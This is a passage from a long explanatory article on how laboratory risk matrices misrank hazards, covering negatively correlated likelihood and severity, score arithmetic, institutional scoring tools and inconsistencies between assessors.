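| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one. The expected loss is *s* × (0.75 − *s*), which peaks at about 0.141 when the two values are equal and falls as they move apart. The low risks have severities between 0.25 and 0.5 and expected losses of at least 0.125. The medium risks lie on either side of that range, where expected losses are below 0.125.

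If hazards are spread evenly along the line, a third are low and two thirds are medium. Two hazards picked at random have different levels 4/9 of the time, and the matrix ranks all of those pairs wrongly. The other 5/9 are ties, and a coin toss orders those correctly half the time. Someone who trusted the levels would therefore put about 28% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for someone who tossed a coin for every pair. The same grid gets about 76% right when probability and severity are independent, so it does worse than random only with particular sets of hazards.

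How well the matrix ranks hazards depends on where they lie relative to the band boundaries, as well as on the negative correlation. If the line is *p* = 1.25 − *s*, the correlation is just as strong, but no hazard is rated low. The hazards whose values of *p* and *s* are closest together are now rated high, and they do have the largest expected losses. The matrix ranks every pair of one medium and one high hazard correctly, and its overall success rate is about 72%.

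Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because people in laboratories, as elsewhere, work to make serious harms rarer.

The approval process probably strengthens the negative correlation between likelihood and severity. Safety offices reject experiments that are likely to cause serious harm, and researchers may not bother to assess those that pose only unlikely, minor harms. The remaining forms would mostly describe frequent minor harms and rare serious ones, even if likelihood and severity were uncorrelated across all experiments. This is an inference from how approval works, and testing it would require good accident frequencies for a range of laboratory hazards, which are hard to get.

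### A test with real infections

Vatanpour and colleagues rated their twelve blood infections to see whether a matrix would rank a smaller risk above a larger one with real data. They chose these infections because health agencies had put great effort into counting them after the HIV and hepatitis C tragedies. They took the frequencies mostly from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996 and judged severity against criteria from the UK's National Health Service.

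Despite the strong negative correlation, every infection the matrix rated medium had a higher risk score than any it rated low. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was rated medium and scored 90, while TT virus, the highest-scoring low risk, scored 3.

The data had a large gap between the rarer and the common infections, so the team fitted a curve to the twelve points and used it to generate four hypothetical infections in the gap. The matrix rated two of these medium, with scores of 0.21 and 0.5. It still rated TT virus low, although that virus scored 3 on the observed data and about 10 on the fitted curve. The matrix therefore ranked smaller risks above a larger one, but only when the hypothetical infections were included.

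This is limited evidence about how often reversals occur. Twelve hazards on one matrix can't show that reversals are rare, and the hypothetical infections were not typical cases, because they came from the outer limits of the curve's 95% prediction intervals. The severity values were also judgements, and they were used in both the matrix and the scores it was tested against.

The reversal comes from how the matrix was coloured. TT virus is in the highest of six frequency bands and the lowest of five severity bands, so its band numbers add up to 7. For both hypothetical infections rated medium, they add up to 6. Each band is about ten times the one below, so a higher total generally means a larger risk, but the colouring gave TT virus the lower level. A different colouring of the same grid would have avoided this particular error.

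Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions. They advise users to consider beforehand whether frequency and severity are likely to be correlated. Julian Talbot, a practitioner who agrees with much of the criticism, argues that findings like Cox's are mainly valid within the scope of their own studies, and that a poorly defined matrix examined apart from its inputs doesn't reflect real-world results. The blood data partly support his argument, since the worst case did not appear among the real infections.

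### Logarithmic axes

The main technical reply to Cox is that the axes should not be evenly spaced. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposed logarithmic axes, where each band is a fixed multiple of the one below. Levine argues that these better separate hazards whose risks differ greatly in size, and that they make the levels easier to assign.

They work because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

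log(expected loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

On these axes, the curves of equal expected loss become straight diagonal lines. If all the bands are equally wide, every cell on a diagonal covers the same range of expected losses, so a designer can give the whole diagonal one risk level. The UK Ministry of Defence describes numerical matrices as having lines of constant risk that run diagonally across the grid.

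This removes many reversals. In the two-by-two example, a risk of 0.7 × 0.05 was rated medium, while a larger risk of 0.4 × 0.35 was rated low. If each axis instead has bands from 0.01 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, both values of the larger risk fall in the top band, but one value of the smaller risk falls in the lower band. The larger risk is therefore on a higher diagonal.

Tenfold bands also improve the ranking of the fuel leaks, provided the bands extend far enough. If they start at one leak a week and one ounce, the drip is two bands higher on frequency and the spill is two bands higher on severity, so both fall on the same diagonal. The matrix now shows a tie instead of a reversal, although the drip's risk is still more than five times as large.

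Neighbouring diagonals still overlap, though. The cell used earlier to show range compression has tenfold bands and starts at $100:

| Diagonal | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting diagonal | $100 | $10,000 |
| One higher | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Two higher | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

A $9,000 risk on the starting diagonal can rank below a $1,100 risk on the next one. Neighbouring diagonals share a tenfold range of values, so the lower-ranked risk can be up to ten times as large as the higher-ranked one. Diagonals two steps apart share only a single value. If hazards are evenly and independently spread on the logarithmic scales within their cells, the matrix will put about 1 in 24 pairs from neighbouring diagonals in the wrong order.

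That is an improvement on Drexel's grid with evenly spaced axes, where a medium risk can be arbitrarily close to zero and a low risk can therefore be any number of times larger. But the limit holds only if every band is the same width and has both an upper and a lower end. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the lowest band must either end above zero or have no lower end. The Department of Defense gives example probability bands that are mostly tenfold, but "remote" runs from one in a thousand down to one in a million, and "improbable" covers everything below that. A single "remote" cell with a tenfold severity band would cover risks that differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

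Laboratories would also have to redraw their scales. The American Chemical Society's "rare" band covers a factor of ten, "possible" covers a factor of five, and "likely" covers less than a factor of two. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, also criticizes linear axes and notes that people wrongly assume different cells cover separate ranges of risk.

### Is expected loss the right yardstick?

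Calling any of these rankings a reversal assumes that the risk with the larger expected loss is more serious, which a defender of the matrix can question. In most matrices, the level never falls when likelihood or severity rises, so one risk can rank above another only if it is more likely or more severe. Whether such a ranking is wrong therefore depends on how much likelihood should count relative to severity, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

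Wall argues that probability and outcome can't define a risk by themselves, because risk also depends on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. In *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk*, Cox questions whether risk is just frequency times severity, even for two risks that are equally severe. Vatanpour and colleagues cite Ball and Watt, who object that sensible spending on safety depends on far more than likelihood and consequence.

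This objection could explain the matrix's ranking of the fuel leaks. An expected-loss calculation counts ten pounds of fuel as 160 times as bad as an ounce, but an ounce might evaporate from a concrete floor while ten pounds reaches a drain. Suppose the harm grows as the amount of fuel raised to the power *a*. The weekly spill is then worse than the drip if 160ᵃ is greater than 840, which requires *a* to be above about 1.33. That is plausible for some leaks, and the matrix ranks those correctly. A strong aversion to large accidents could justify the same ranking.

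The two-by-two example is harder to justify. The matrix ranks both 0.7 × 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.7 (probability first) above 0.4 × 0.35. If severity counts as *s*ᵃ, the frequent mild risk is larger than the third risk only when *a* is below about 0.29, so that severity barely matters. The rare severe risk is larger than the third only when *a* is above 3, so that doubling the severity makes a harm more than eight times as bad. No single value of *a* meets both conditions, so no such weighting of severity, however unusual, can produce the matrix's ranking if it is applied consistently.

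Some reversals don't depend on how risk is measured. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give an example from weather forecasting. One forecast has a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, which makes a 27% chance of weather that is at least moderate. Another has an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. In their example matrix, any probability below 10% is "unlikely", so rating each outcome separately produces no warning for the first forecast and a yellow warning for the second.

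The same thing can happen on the American Chemical Society's table. Suppose one reaction has a 9% chance each of a minor, a moderate and a life-threatening injury. These risks are rated 2, 3 and 4, all low. Another reaction has an 11% chance of a moderate injury and no other danger. Its rating is 6, which is medium. Anyone who wants to avoid injuries would still prefer the second reaction, because the first is more likely to injure someone, more likely to injure them at least moderately, and the only one that could kill them.

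Taggart and Wilke solve this by making the severity bands cumulative, so that forecasters rate the chance of weather that is "moderate or worse" instead of "moderate". On a laboratory form, the first reaction would then have an 18% chance of causing an injury that is moderate or worse. That chance counts as "possible", so the reaction would be rated 6, the same as the second reaction.

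## What goes wrong when scores are multiplied or added?

Many laboratory forms number their bands and then calculate with the numbers. Tools from the American Chemical Society and Drexel University multiply severity by likelihood, and others add up half a dozen ratings. The result depends partly on which numbers the designer happened to choose, even though it looks like a measurement.

### Why the arithmetic has no fixed meaning

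Krisper uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain which calculations suit which numbers. On a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, multiplying and dividing make sense, so 4 kg is twice 2 kg. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences make sense but ratios don't. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. On an ordinal scale, neither differences nor ratios make sense.

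Band scores are ordinal, so a designer could replace 1 to 5 with any other rising numbers and every band would still mean the same thing. The products would not keep the same order, though. Krisper lists several ways to number five bands, and three of them are enough to show the problem. Suppose risk A has a very low likelihood and a very high severity, while risk B has a low likelihood and a medium severity:

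| Numbers for the five bands | Risk A | Risk B | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | A |

Nobody has changed an estimate, but the order has changed. The second row also shows the danger of starting at zero, because a very unlikely catastrophe then scores nothing at all. (The American Chemical Society's zero avoids this, because it applies only to hazards that are absent.)

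If one risk is in a higher band on one axis and no lower on the other, it gets the higher product whichever increasing positive numbers the designer assigns to the bands. The choice of numbers can affect the ranking only when one risk is likelier and the other more severe, which is true of 36 of the 120 possible pairs of cells on a four-by-four grid. Unfortunately, those are the pairs for which a safety officer would want a formula, since the ranking of the others is obvious.

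The choice between adding and multiplying can also change how risks rank. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6, with no reason given. Wall writes the formula as a product, but the numbers in the cells are weighted sums. In a product, the weights would not affect the ranking, because they would multiply every score by the same 0.24. With the weighted sum, an almost certain event with negligible consequences scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, and a catastrophic event that almost never happens scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. Multiplying the same band scores gives 5 and 4, which reverses the order.

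Adding the two band numbers makes sense on the logarithmic grids described earlier, because their sum identifies the diagonal and so roughly follows expected loss. Multiplying them has no similar justification. With tenfold bands, risk A in the table has about ten times the expected loss of risk B, yet A ranks lower in the first row. Thomas and colleagues found no mathematical theory that justifies multiplying scores, and suggest that people do it to try to imitate expected loss.

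### Counting up or counting down

The designer also has to decide whether high or low numbers mean danger. In 25 of the 30 petroleum papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, a higher score meant a likelier or worse outcome, and in the other five it meant the opposite. This choice can change how risks rank when people multiply the scores.

The drilling example from earlier has six bands on each axis. Counting down turns each score *s* into 7 − *s*, and the lowest product then marks the most urgent risk:

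| Risk (probability × consequence) | Counting up | Rank | Counting down | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe losses of drilling fluid | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 |
| Loss of well control | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 |
| Blowout | 2 × 6 = 12 | 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 |

A blowout goes from last place to first. Oil IT's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a report on Bratvold's 2013 talk presenting this work, says he asked whether such a technique would stand up in court. Adding the scores avoids this particular problem because the order is the same in both directions, with totals of 9, 8 and 8 counting up and 5, 6 and 6 counting down.

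Neither multiplied ranking matches expected loss. If a blowout costs $50 million, a loss of well control $12.5 million and severe fluid losses $3 million (the middle of their band), the expected losses are $2.5 million, $1.25 million and $1.2 million. Scores that count up, the more common practice, rank the three in reverse order, although the expected losses for loss of well control and severe fluid losses are nearly equal.

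The ranking also depends on the band limits, as the earlier example with multiples of 2.15 and 2.20 showed. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of the paper, reports only one exception, which is that changing the width of the consequence bands made no difference if their scores counted up.

Scores distort distances as well as order, as the earlier comparison of drilling costs and severity scores showed. Thomas and colleagues measure this distortion with a "lie factor", an idea borrowed from Edward Tufte, who writes about chart design. The size of the lie factor in practice is unclear. JPT reports that none of the 30 papers contained enough numbers to calculate it, while Oil IT reports that every paper the team analysed distorted at least one axis.

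### The American Chemical Society's weighted scale

The American Chemical Society noticed a problem of this kind in its own linear table, which gives a rare lethal exposure the same low score as a certain event that injures nobody. In its second version, the severity values are 1, 5, 10 and 20, and the probability values stay the same:

| Probability | No injuries (1) | Minor (5) | Moderate (10) | Life-threatening (20) |
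|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (90–100%) | 4 Low | 20 High | 40 High | 80 Critical |
| 3 (50–90%) | 3 Low | 15 Medium | 30 High | 60 Critical |
| 2 (10–50%) | 2 Low | 10 Medium | 20 High | 40 High |
| 1 (1–10%) | 1 Low | 5 Low | 10 Medium | 20 High |

This change fixes the case that prompted it. A rare life-threatening injury is now rated high, and an event that is certain to happen but injures nobody is still rated low. All potentially lethal work is now rated at least high. Three other cells also move up a level.

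However, one cell drops from critical on the linear table to high on the weighted one. It covers an almost certain moderate injury, and the expected response changes from "intolerable" to "tolerable with strict controls". The moderate band extends to "life impacting" injuries, so this is an odd result for a revision meant to take severe outcomes more seriously.

The hydrofluoric acid experiment shows another problem. It scores 20 × 2 = 40 before controls and 20 × 1 = 20 afterwards, and both scores count as high. Treating all lethal hazards as high is a defensible policy, but it means readers can't tell from the level whether the student has a fume hood.

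The weighted table also gives a score of 20 to three very different risks:

- a rare life-threatening injury (1 × 20)
- a possible moderate injury (2 × 10)
- an almost certain minor injury (4 × 5)

If the severity values were real quantities, one life-threatening injury would be as bad as two moderate injuries or four minor ones. It would also be as bad as 20 events that injure nobody, which is hard to make sense of.

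The probability values are just as compressed. An almost certain event counts four times as much as a rare one, but the middle of its band (95%) is about 17 times the middle of the "rare" band (5.5%). Multiplying the Society's severity values by these actual probabilities separates the three risks:

| Risk | Score in the table | Middle of probability band × severity value |
|---|---|---|
| Rare life-threatening injury | 20 | 5.5% × 20 = 1.1 |
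| Possible moderate injury | 20 | 30% × 10 = 3.0 |
| Almost certain minor injury | 20 | 95% × 5 = 4.75 |

The life-threatening injury now comes last, which few people would accept. The severity values are therefore too close together to use with real probabilities. They give more sensible results in the published table because the probability values there are also too close together, so the two errors partly cancel out. For the first and last risks to be equal, a life-threatening injury would have to be about 17 times as bad as a minor one, and most people would probably put the figure much higher.

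### The University of Illinois and its extra rule

The University of Illinois spreads the severity values further. Its guidance asks researchers to go through a procedure step by step, work out what could fail, and score each failure from 1 to 9 for probability and from 1 to 49 for severity. The severity values are the squares of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, so the designer presumably wanted a steeper scale and did not get the numbers from injury data. The products are:

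| Severity | Extremely unlikely (1) | Remote (3) | Occasional (5) | Reasonably possible (7) | Frequent (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on safety (1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Minor effects, no injuries (4) | 4 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Light, first-aid injuries (9) | 9 | 27 | 45 | 63 | 81 |
| Heavy injuries (16) | 16 | 48 | 80 | 112 | 144 |
| Critical (25) | 25 | 75 | 125 | 175 | 225 |
| Catastrophic, including death (49) | 49 | 147 | 245 | 343 | 441 |

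The researcher has to look for ways to lower any risk that scores above 63. That includes frequent first-aid injuries, which score 81, but an extremely unlikely death scores only 49, so a laboratory going by the score alone could leave that risk as it is.

The university prevents this with a rule that any failure with a possible critical or catastrophic outcome needs further review, whatever its score. The rule makes a difference in only two cells, the 25 and the 49 in the first column, because every other critical or catastrophic failure already scores above 63. But those two cells cover the accidents that laboratories most easily dismiss. The university also recommends evaluating procedures that fail frequently, even when they raise no safety concern and score only 9.

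The higher score for first-aid injuries may be right. If "frequent" means once a week and "extremely unlikely" means once a century, the comparison is between 5,200 first-aid injuries and one death, and people could reasonably disagree about which is worse. But the score uses a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 5,200 to 1, and the scale doesn't give a rate for either word, so scores of 81 and 49 don't show which hazard is worse.

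### Adding up the safeguards

The University of Illinois also recommends LabRAT, a form for chemical procedures that adds scores instead of multiplying them. The researcher rates several categories from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk), including the hazards of the materials, the amounts, the engineering controls and the worker's experience. Adding lets a low score in one category offset a high one in another. A large amount of a harmless substance could score 0 for hazard and 5 for amount, while a tiny amount of a very toxic substance, which could poison someone, could score 5 for hazard and 0 for amount. Both add 5 to the total.

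The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offers a more elaborate tool that adds scores, the *Semi-Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool for Biological Risk Assessments* (2026), on its website. The tool is a spreadsheet for clinical and public health laboratories. A disclaimer in the user guide says the document does not represent the agency's official position.

The user scores six likelihood factors from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The spreadsheet multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It calculates a consequence score in the same way from two factors, the severity of the disease (80%) and the availability of vaccines and treatments (20%). It then plots the two totals on a matrix that runs from green to red.

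In the guide's worked example, staff at a laboratory that tests samples for H5N1 avian influenza might misuse the biosafety cabinet. Before mitigation, the likelihood score is 3.20. The laboratory then retrains its staff, introduces checklists, improves the cabinet's certification and maintenance, and reinforces the rules on protective equipment. The score drops to 2.05, which moves the risk from high to moderate.

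The last column in the table below is a hypothetical second laboratory. It works with the same virus and everything about it is perfect, except that it has few or none of the engineering controls it needs:

| Likelihood factor | Weight | Cabinet misuse, before | Cabinet misuse, after | Failed engineering controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard exposure characteristics | 20% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Staff training and competency | 20% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
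| Engineering controls | 15% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Administrative controls | 15% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Procedural controls | 15% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal protective equipment | 15% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Likelihood score** | | **3.20** | **2.05** | **2.05** |

The second laboratory also scores 2.05. If its staff have the same access to vaccines and treatments, its consequence score is also the same, and both laboratories are at the same point on the matrix. Under the guide's example criteria, a moderate risk may be acceptable with existing controls. A laboratory could therefore handle avian influenza without a working cabinet and get the same result as one that has just fixed its problems.

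This happens because the effects of safeguards in series multiply, but the spreadsheet adds them. If a cabinet lets through 1% of an aerosol and a respirator lets through 10% of what reaches it, together they let through 0.1%. Without the cabinet, the worker breathes in 10%, a hundred times as much. In the spreadsheet, losing all engineering controls adds at most 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 to the likelihood score. Even if the second laboratory also had no protective equipment, its score would be 2.50, well below the 3.20 for the laboratory that misused its cabinet.

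The result also depends on the weights. If the designers moved ten percentage points from administrative controls to engineering controls, the laboratory that fixed its problems would still score 2.05, but the one without engineering controls would score 2.35. According to the guide, the weights come from expert discussions and practical use, and nobody has validated them externally. Institutions may change the weights, and the guide advises them to check whether reasonable changes would alter their decisions.

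More worryingly, the tool counts a disease's transmissibility towards likelihood, as part of the hazard exposure characteristics, and not towards consequence. This makes some sense for the worker, who is more likely to catch a disease that spreads easily, but such a disease can also infect people outside the laboratory.

Suppose two pathogens are equally deadly and have no vaccine or treatment, but one is fragile and hardly spreads while the other is stable and spreads easily. Both get the maximum consequence score of 4, even though the first might kill a technician and the second might start an epidemic. The second scores 0.6 higher for likelihood, but the laboratory can cancel that out by improving its staff training from the worst score to the best. Sandia's grid handles this better because its definition of a catastrophic consequence includes easy spread.

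The guide describes the scores as ranked categories and warns that a 4 does not mean twice the risk of a 2. It says that mistakes in the categories or weights can move a risk into a different region of the matrix, produce false precision, or lead assessors to inconsistent results. It also tells users not to judge acceptability by colour or score alone, and notes that the tool may be unsuitable for novel, highly uncertain or high-consequence work. These warnings are sensible, but they don't make the sums valid, because a weighted sum treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and ranked categories give no reason to assume that.

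### LARA, a score with many factors

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, have tried several ways around these problems. Ouédraogo and colleagues introduced their method, Laboratory Assessment and Risk Analysis (LARA), in 2011. It rates severity, probability, detectability and "worsening factors", which range from language barriers to missing protective equipment.

*Expert Judgements in Risk Analysis* (Pluess, Groso and Meyer, 2013) compares three formulas for combining the ratings. The simplest multiplies all four, which spreads the results unevenly over the scale. Even two scores from 1 to 5 have only 14 possible products between 1 and 25, and ten of those are 12 or lower. Multiplying the scores also shrinks differences in probability. In LARA, fewer than 0.03 accidents per million hours worked scores 1 and more than 6.08 scores 5, so a rate at least 200 times as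 high counts only five times as much.

The second formula adds the logarithms of the four ratings. This changes the spacing of the results but not their order, because a larger product always has a larger logarithm. Ouédraogo and colleagues' first index could also give different combinations of factors the same value, so they added weights to give each combination its own number. The choice of weights then determines which of the previously tied risks ranks highest.

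The third formula uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables. It first produces a probability for each of five risk levels rather than one score, which preserves some of the assessor's uncertainty. To compare hazards, it then multiplies each probability by an "adversity factor" and adds the results into a single index. The researchers also generate the probability tables from an assumed type of distribution. The network is more flexible than multiplying scores, but its output still depends on numbers somebody chose, which are harder to find than the weights in a spreadsheet.

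Pluess, Meyer and colleagues compared LARA with established methods at EPFL and the University of Pardubice in the Czech Republic in *Joint applicability test of software for laboratory assessment and risk analysis* (2016). They found LARA easier to use, and its results broadly agreed with those of the other methods. For the synthesis of methyl nitrate, a sensitive liquid explosive, LARA correctly ranked an explosion as the most important risk. A team of experts using HAZOP, a structured search for ways a process can depart from the plan, also identified what could set off the explosion, including impure methanol, which had already caused an accident during a test synthesis.

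## Why do assessors rate the same experiment differently?

Two people who enter different ratings will get different answers, even with the best formula for combining them. The American Chemical Society's guide lists "User variability is increased" as a limitation of its scored checklists, in which users rate severity and probability. Its plain checklist allows only "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and the guide lists lower user variability as an advantage. The Society still offers the scored versions because yes-or-no answers can oversimplify the severity of a hazard.

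A small disagreement often changes the result. On the Society's linear table, two assessors who differ by one band on one axis get different risk levels in 14 of the 24 possible cases. They can also disagree on either axis. If they choose the same severity band 80% of the time and the same likelihood band 70% of the time, and agreement on one axis is independent of agreement on the other, they choose the same cell only 56% of the time.

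Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, examined ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. They found that assessors may give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still vary widely after lengthy reflection and learning. They attribute this to different worldviews and beliefs, and to other psychological and social factors that people seldom acknowledge. Laboratory ratings might vary less, since chemists share more training than people who assess leisure activities do. But they might also vary more, since a new experiment has no accident statistics like those for road travel.

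All of this concerns how people produce a rating. People can also misread a finished matrix, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

### The same word for different chances

Most likelihood bands have names such as "rare" or "possible", and institutions attach different numbers to them. The University of Greenwich's *H&S Risk Assessment Matrix* and the University of Auckland's *HSW Risk Assessment Matrix* (2026) both define their bands with percentages, as the American Chemical Society does, but the same chance can get a different description from each:

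| Chance | American Chemical Society | University of Greenwich | University of Auckland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Rare | Rare | Conceivable, but not expected |
| 8% | Rare | Unlikely | Conceivable, but not expected |
| 15% | Possible | Unlikely | May occur in some circumstances |
| 60% | Likely | Likely | Will occur in most circumstances |
| 80% | Likely | No band | Will occur in most circumstances |

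The World Health Organization uses "rare" to mean almost impossible, which doesn't fit a 9% chance. A researcher who moves to an institution that defines such words differently, but keeps using the old definitions, will give different ratings from the new colleagues even if they all agree about the chemistry.

Severity words have the same problem. Carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, can cause permanent memory problems. The University of Auckland puts significant long-term illness in the same band as death. On the American Chemical Society's scale, an assessor could call the same injury "moderate", because that band extends to life-impacting injuries, or "high", because the exposure was life-threatening. Pickering (2010) notes in *Risk Matrices* that some organisations use one matrix for business risks and another for workplace hazards, and that mismatched descriptions may cause confusion.

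The usual remedy is to define each band with numbers. Without them, a student who means 2% and a safety officer who means 20% can both write "unlikely" without noticing that they disagree. But the definitions can be inconsistent too. The University of Greenwich defines "unlikely" as 6 to 20% and gives "once in the next 20 years" as an example. Its other examples suggest that the percentages are yearly, and an event that happens once in 20 years has about a 5% chance each year, which the university calls "rare". An assessor who goes by the percentage will therefore choose a different band from one who goes by the example.

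Better names for the bands could also help. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, surveyed undergraduates to help designers choose them. Such a survey can find words that people are less likely to confuse, but assessors who use those words may still disagree about a real hazard if they picture different accidents.

### Which accident?

The American Chemical Society's guide includes a what-if analysis that lists ten things that could go wrong when using a toxic or flammable gas from a small cylinder in a fume hood. All have "serious" consequences, but the probability is low for four, moderate for five and very high for one, a power cut that stops the hood's fan. If a form has room for only one likelihood, an assessor could defend low, moderate or very high.

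Suppose the gas is carbon monoxide, which is both poisonous and flammable, and a student uses it once a week for 50 weeks a year. The assessor could rate the most likely accident, the worst credible one or the worst conceivable one. With some assumed chances, the Society's two tables give:

| Accident | Severity | Chance in a year | Linear table | Weighted table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely: a fitting leaks and the student gets a headache | Minor | 60% | 2 × 3 = 6 Medium | 5 × 3 = 15 Medium |
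| Worst credible: the hood stops and the student collapses | Life-threatening | 5% | 4 × 1 = 4 Low | 20 × 1 = 20 High |
| Worst conceivable: the gas explodes and kills several people | Life-threatening | Under 0.1% | 4 × 1 = 4 Low | 20 × 1 = 20 High |

An assessor who imagines a worse accident reports a lower risk on the linear table but a higher one on the weighted table. So a safety office can't correct for pessimistic or optimistic assessors without knowing which accident each of them had in mind.

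Official instructions don't always settle the question. The University of Notre Dame's *Laboratory Risk Assessment Tool (Lab R.A.T.) Guidelines* tell researchers to consider the "worst-case credible consequence" and, in the next sentence, to evaluate "the most probable level of severity". For the carbon monoxide experiment, the worst credible consequence is a collapse, but the most probable may be a headache. Perhaps the university means the most probable outcome once a serious accident has happened, but a student could reasonably read it either way.

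Assessors can also mean different things by likelihood. The University of Notre Dame tells researchers to assume that the equipment fails and exposes someone, and then to estimate how likely an injury is with the existing controls, because nobody can predict when a system will fail. This saves the researcher from guessing at a failure rate, but the result is very different from the chance of the whole accident. Suppose the hood has an 8% chance of stopping during a run at some point in the year, and the student collapses in 60% of such cases. The chance of a collapse that year is 8% × 60%, or about 5%. On the American Chemical Society's scale, 5% is "rare" and 60% is "likely", so the same life-threatening accident rates 4 (low) using the chance for the year and 12 (critical) using the Notre Dame method. Buying a more reliable hood also doesn't lower the Notre Dame rating, because the researcher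 has already assumed that the hood fails.

Universities also disagree about whether severity ratings should account for controls. The University of Notre Dame, in the US, tells assessors to rate severity as if there were no controls. The University of Technology Sydney, in *Assess risk*, tells them to take existing controls into account for both severity and likelihood. If a gas alarm gets the student out of the room early enough, the worst credible outcome might be a headache instead of a collapse. An assessor following the Sydney instructions could then lower the severity rating, while one following Notre Dame's could not.

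### Over what period, and in how many pieces?

The 5% chance of a collapse is for a year of weekly runs, which corresponds to about 0.1% per run. Over *n* runs, the chance of at least one collapse is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Since the American Chemical Society's percentages have no stated period, an assessor could choose any of these:

| Period | Runs | Chance of a collapse | Rating on the linear table |
|---|---|---|---|
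| One run | 1 | 0.1% | 4 Low |
| One year | 50 | 5% | 4 Low |
| A four-year doctorate | 200 | 18% | 8 High |
| The apparatus's 15-year life | 750 | 53% | 12 Critical |

The gas, the hood and the procedure are the same in every row. The University of Auckland's definitions of its bands don't specify a time period either.

Splitting a hazard into separate entries also changes its rating. Suppose each of the ten failures in the what-if analysis has a 2.5% chance per year of causing a life-threatening injury. (The 5% chance of a collapse then covers two of them, a power cut and a mechanical failure of the fan.) If the assessor lists the failures separately, each one is "rare", scores 4 and counts as low. If the assessor combines them into a single entry for a life-threatening injury from the gas, the chance is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, which is "possible", scores 8 and counts as high.

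This is the accident splitting that the UK Ministry of Defence warns about, but here it can happen without bad intent. A careful student who thinks of ten ways to get hurt will naturally write ten rows, and the experiment will look safer than on the form of a careless student who writes one.

A form could get everyone to estimate the same thing by defining likelihood as the chance that anyone suffers a given harm or worse, from any cause, within one year and with the listed controls in place. The University of Notre Dame already recommends much of this, advising researchers to describe where an accident would happen, to whom, what would trigger it and what the outcome would be. Specifying a time period and combining all causes would remove the differences in the examples above, because those assessors agree about the facts and are only answering different questions. A better definition won't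 resolve disagreements about the facts.

### Experience, values and the middle of the scale

Pickering lists many influences on a subjective rating, including experience, how well the assessor understands the risk, whether they control it, whether they chose to take it and how close they are to its benefits. A professor who designed the experiment and a technician who has to clean up after it differ on most of these.

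Experience can mislead even a careful assessor. Suppose a chemist has used the carbon monoxide set-up every week for four years without an accident. These 200 safe runs feel like strong evidence, but by the earlier arithmetic they only rule out an accident chance above about 1.5% per run, or 53% per year, so the chance could still be in the "likely" band. A colleague who once saw someone collapse might choose that band straight away, and one laboratory's records may not be enough to show who is right.

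Some errors are common to many assessors. Smith (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, looked in risk matrices from industry for the distortions that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in how people judge probability and value. The data showed evidence of three biases: likelihood ratings moved towards the centre of the scale, consequence ratings were systematically too high, and people placed risks on the grid with a diagonal bias. Pickering links the centring to people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, and to avoid the ends of a scale. The petroleum papers described earlier show the same pattern.

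On the American Chemical Society's linear table, centring would move a rare moderate injury from 3 (low) up to 6 (medium), and an almost certain one from 12 (critical) down to 9 (high). However, a cluster of ratings in the middle doesn't prove bias by itself, because the hazards might belong there. Companies may leave trivial risks off a matrix, and they may stop intolerable work before anyone rates it.

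A shared bias also makes assessors agree more often. Two people who choose at random among four likelihood bands match a quarter of the time. If both avoid the highest and lowest bands, they match half the time, although neither knows anything more about the experiment. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the ratings are right.

The American Chemical Society says that users of the scored checklists need more training to rate consistently and accurately, and that training matters most when an institution compares results between groups or departments. But in Ball and Watt's work, ratings remained scattered even after reflection and learning. If a disagreement comes from different values, more information about the hazard may not change it.

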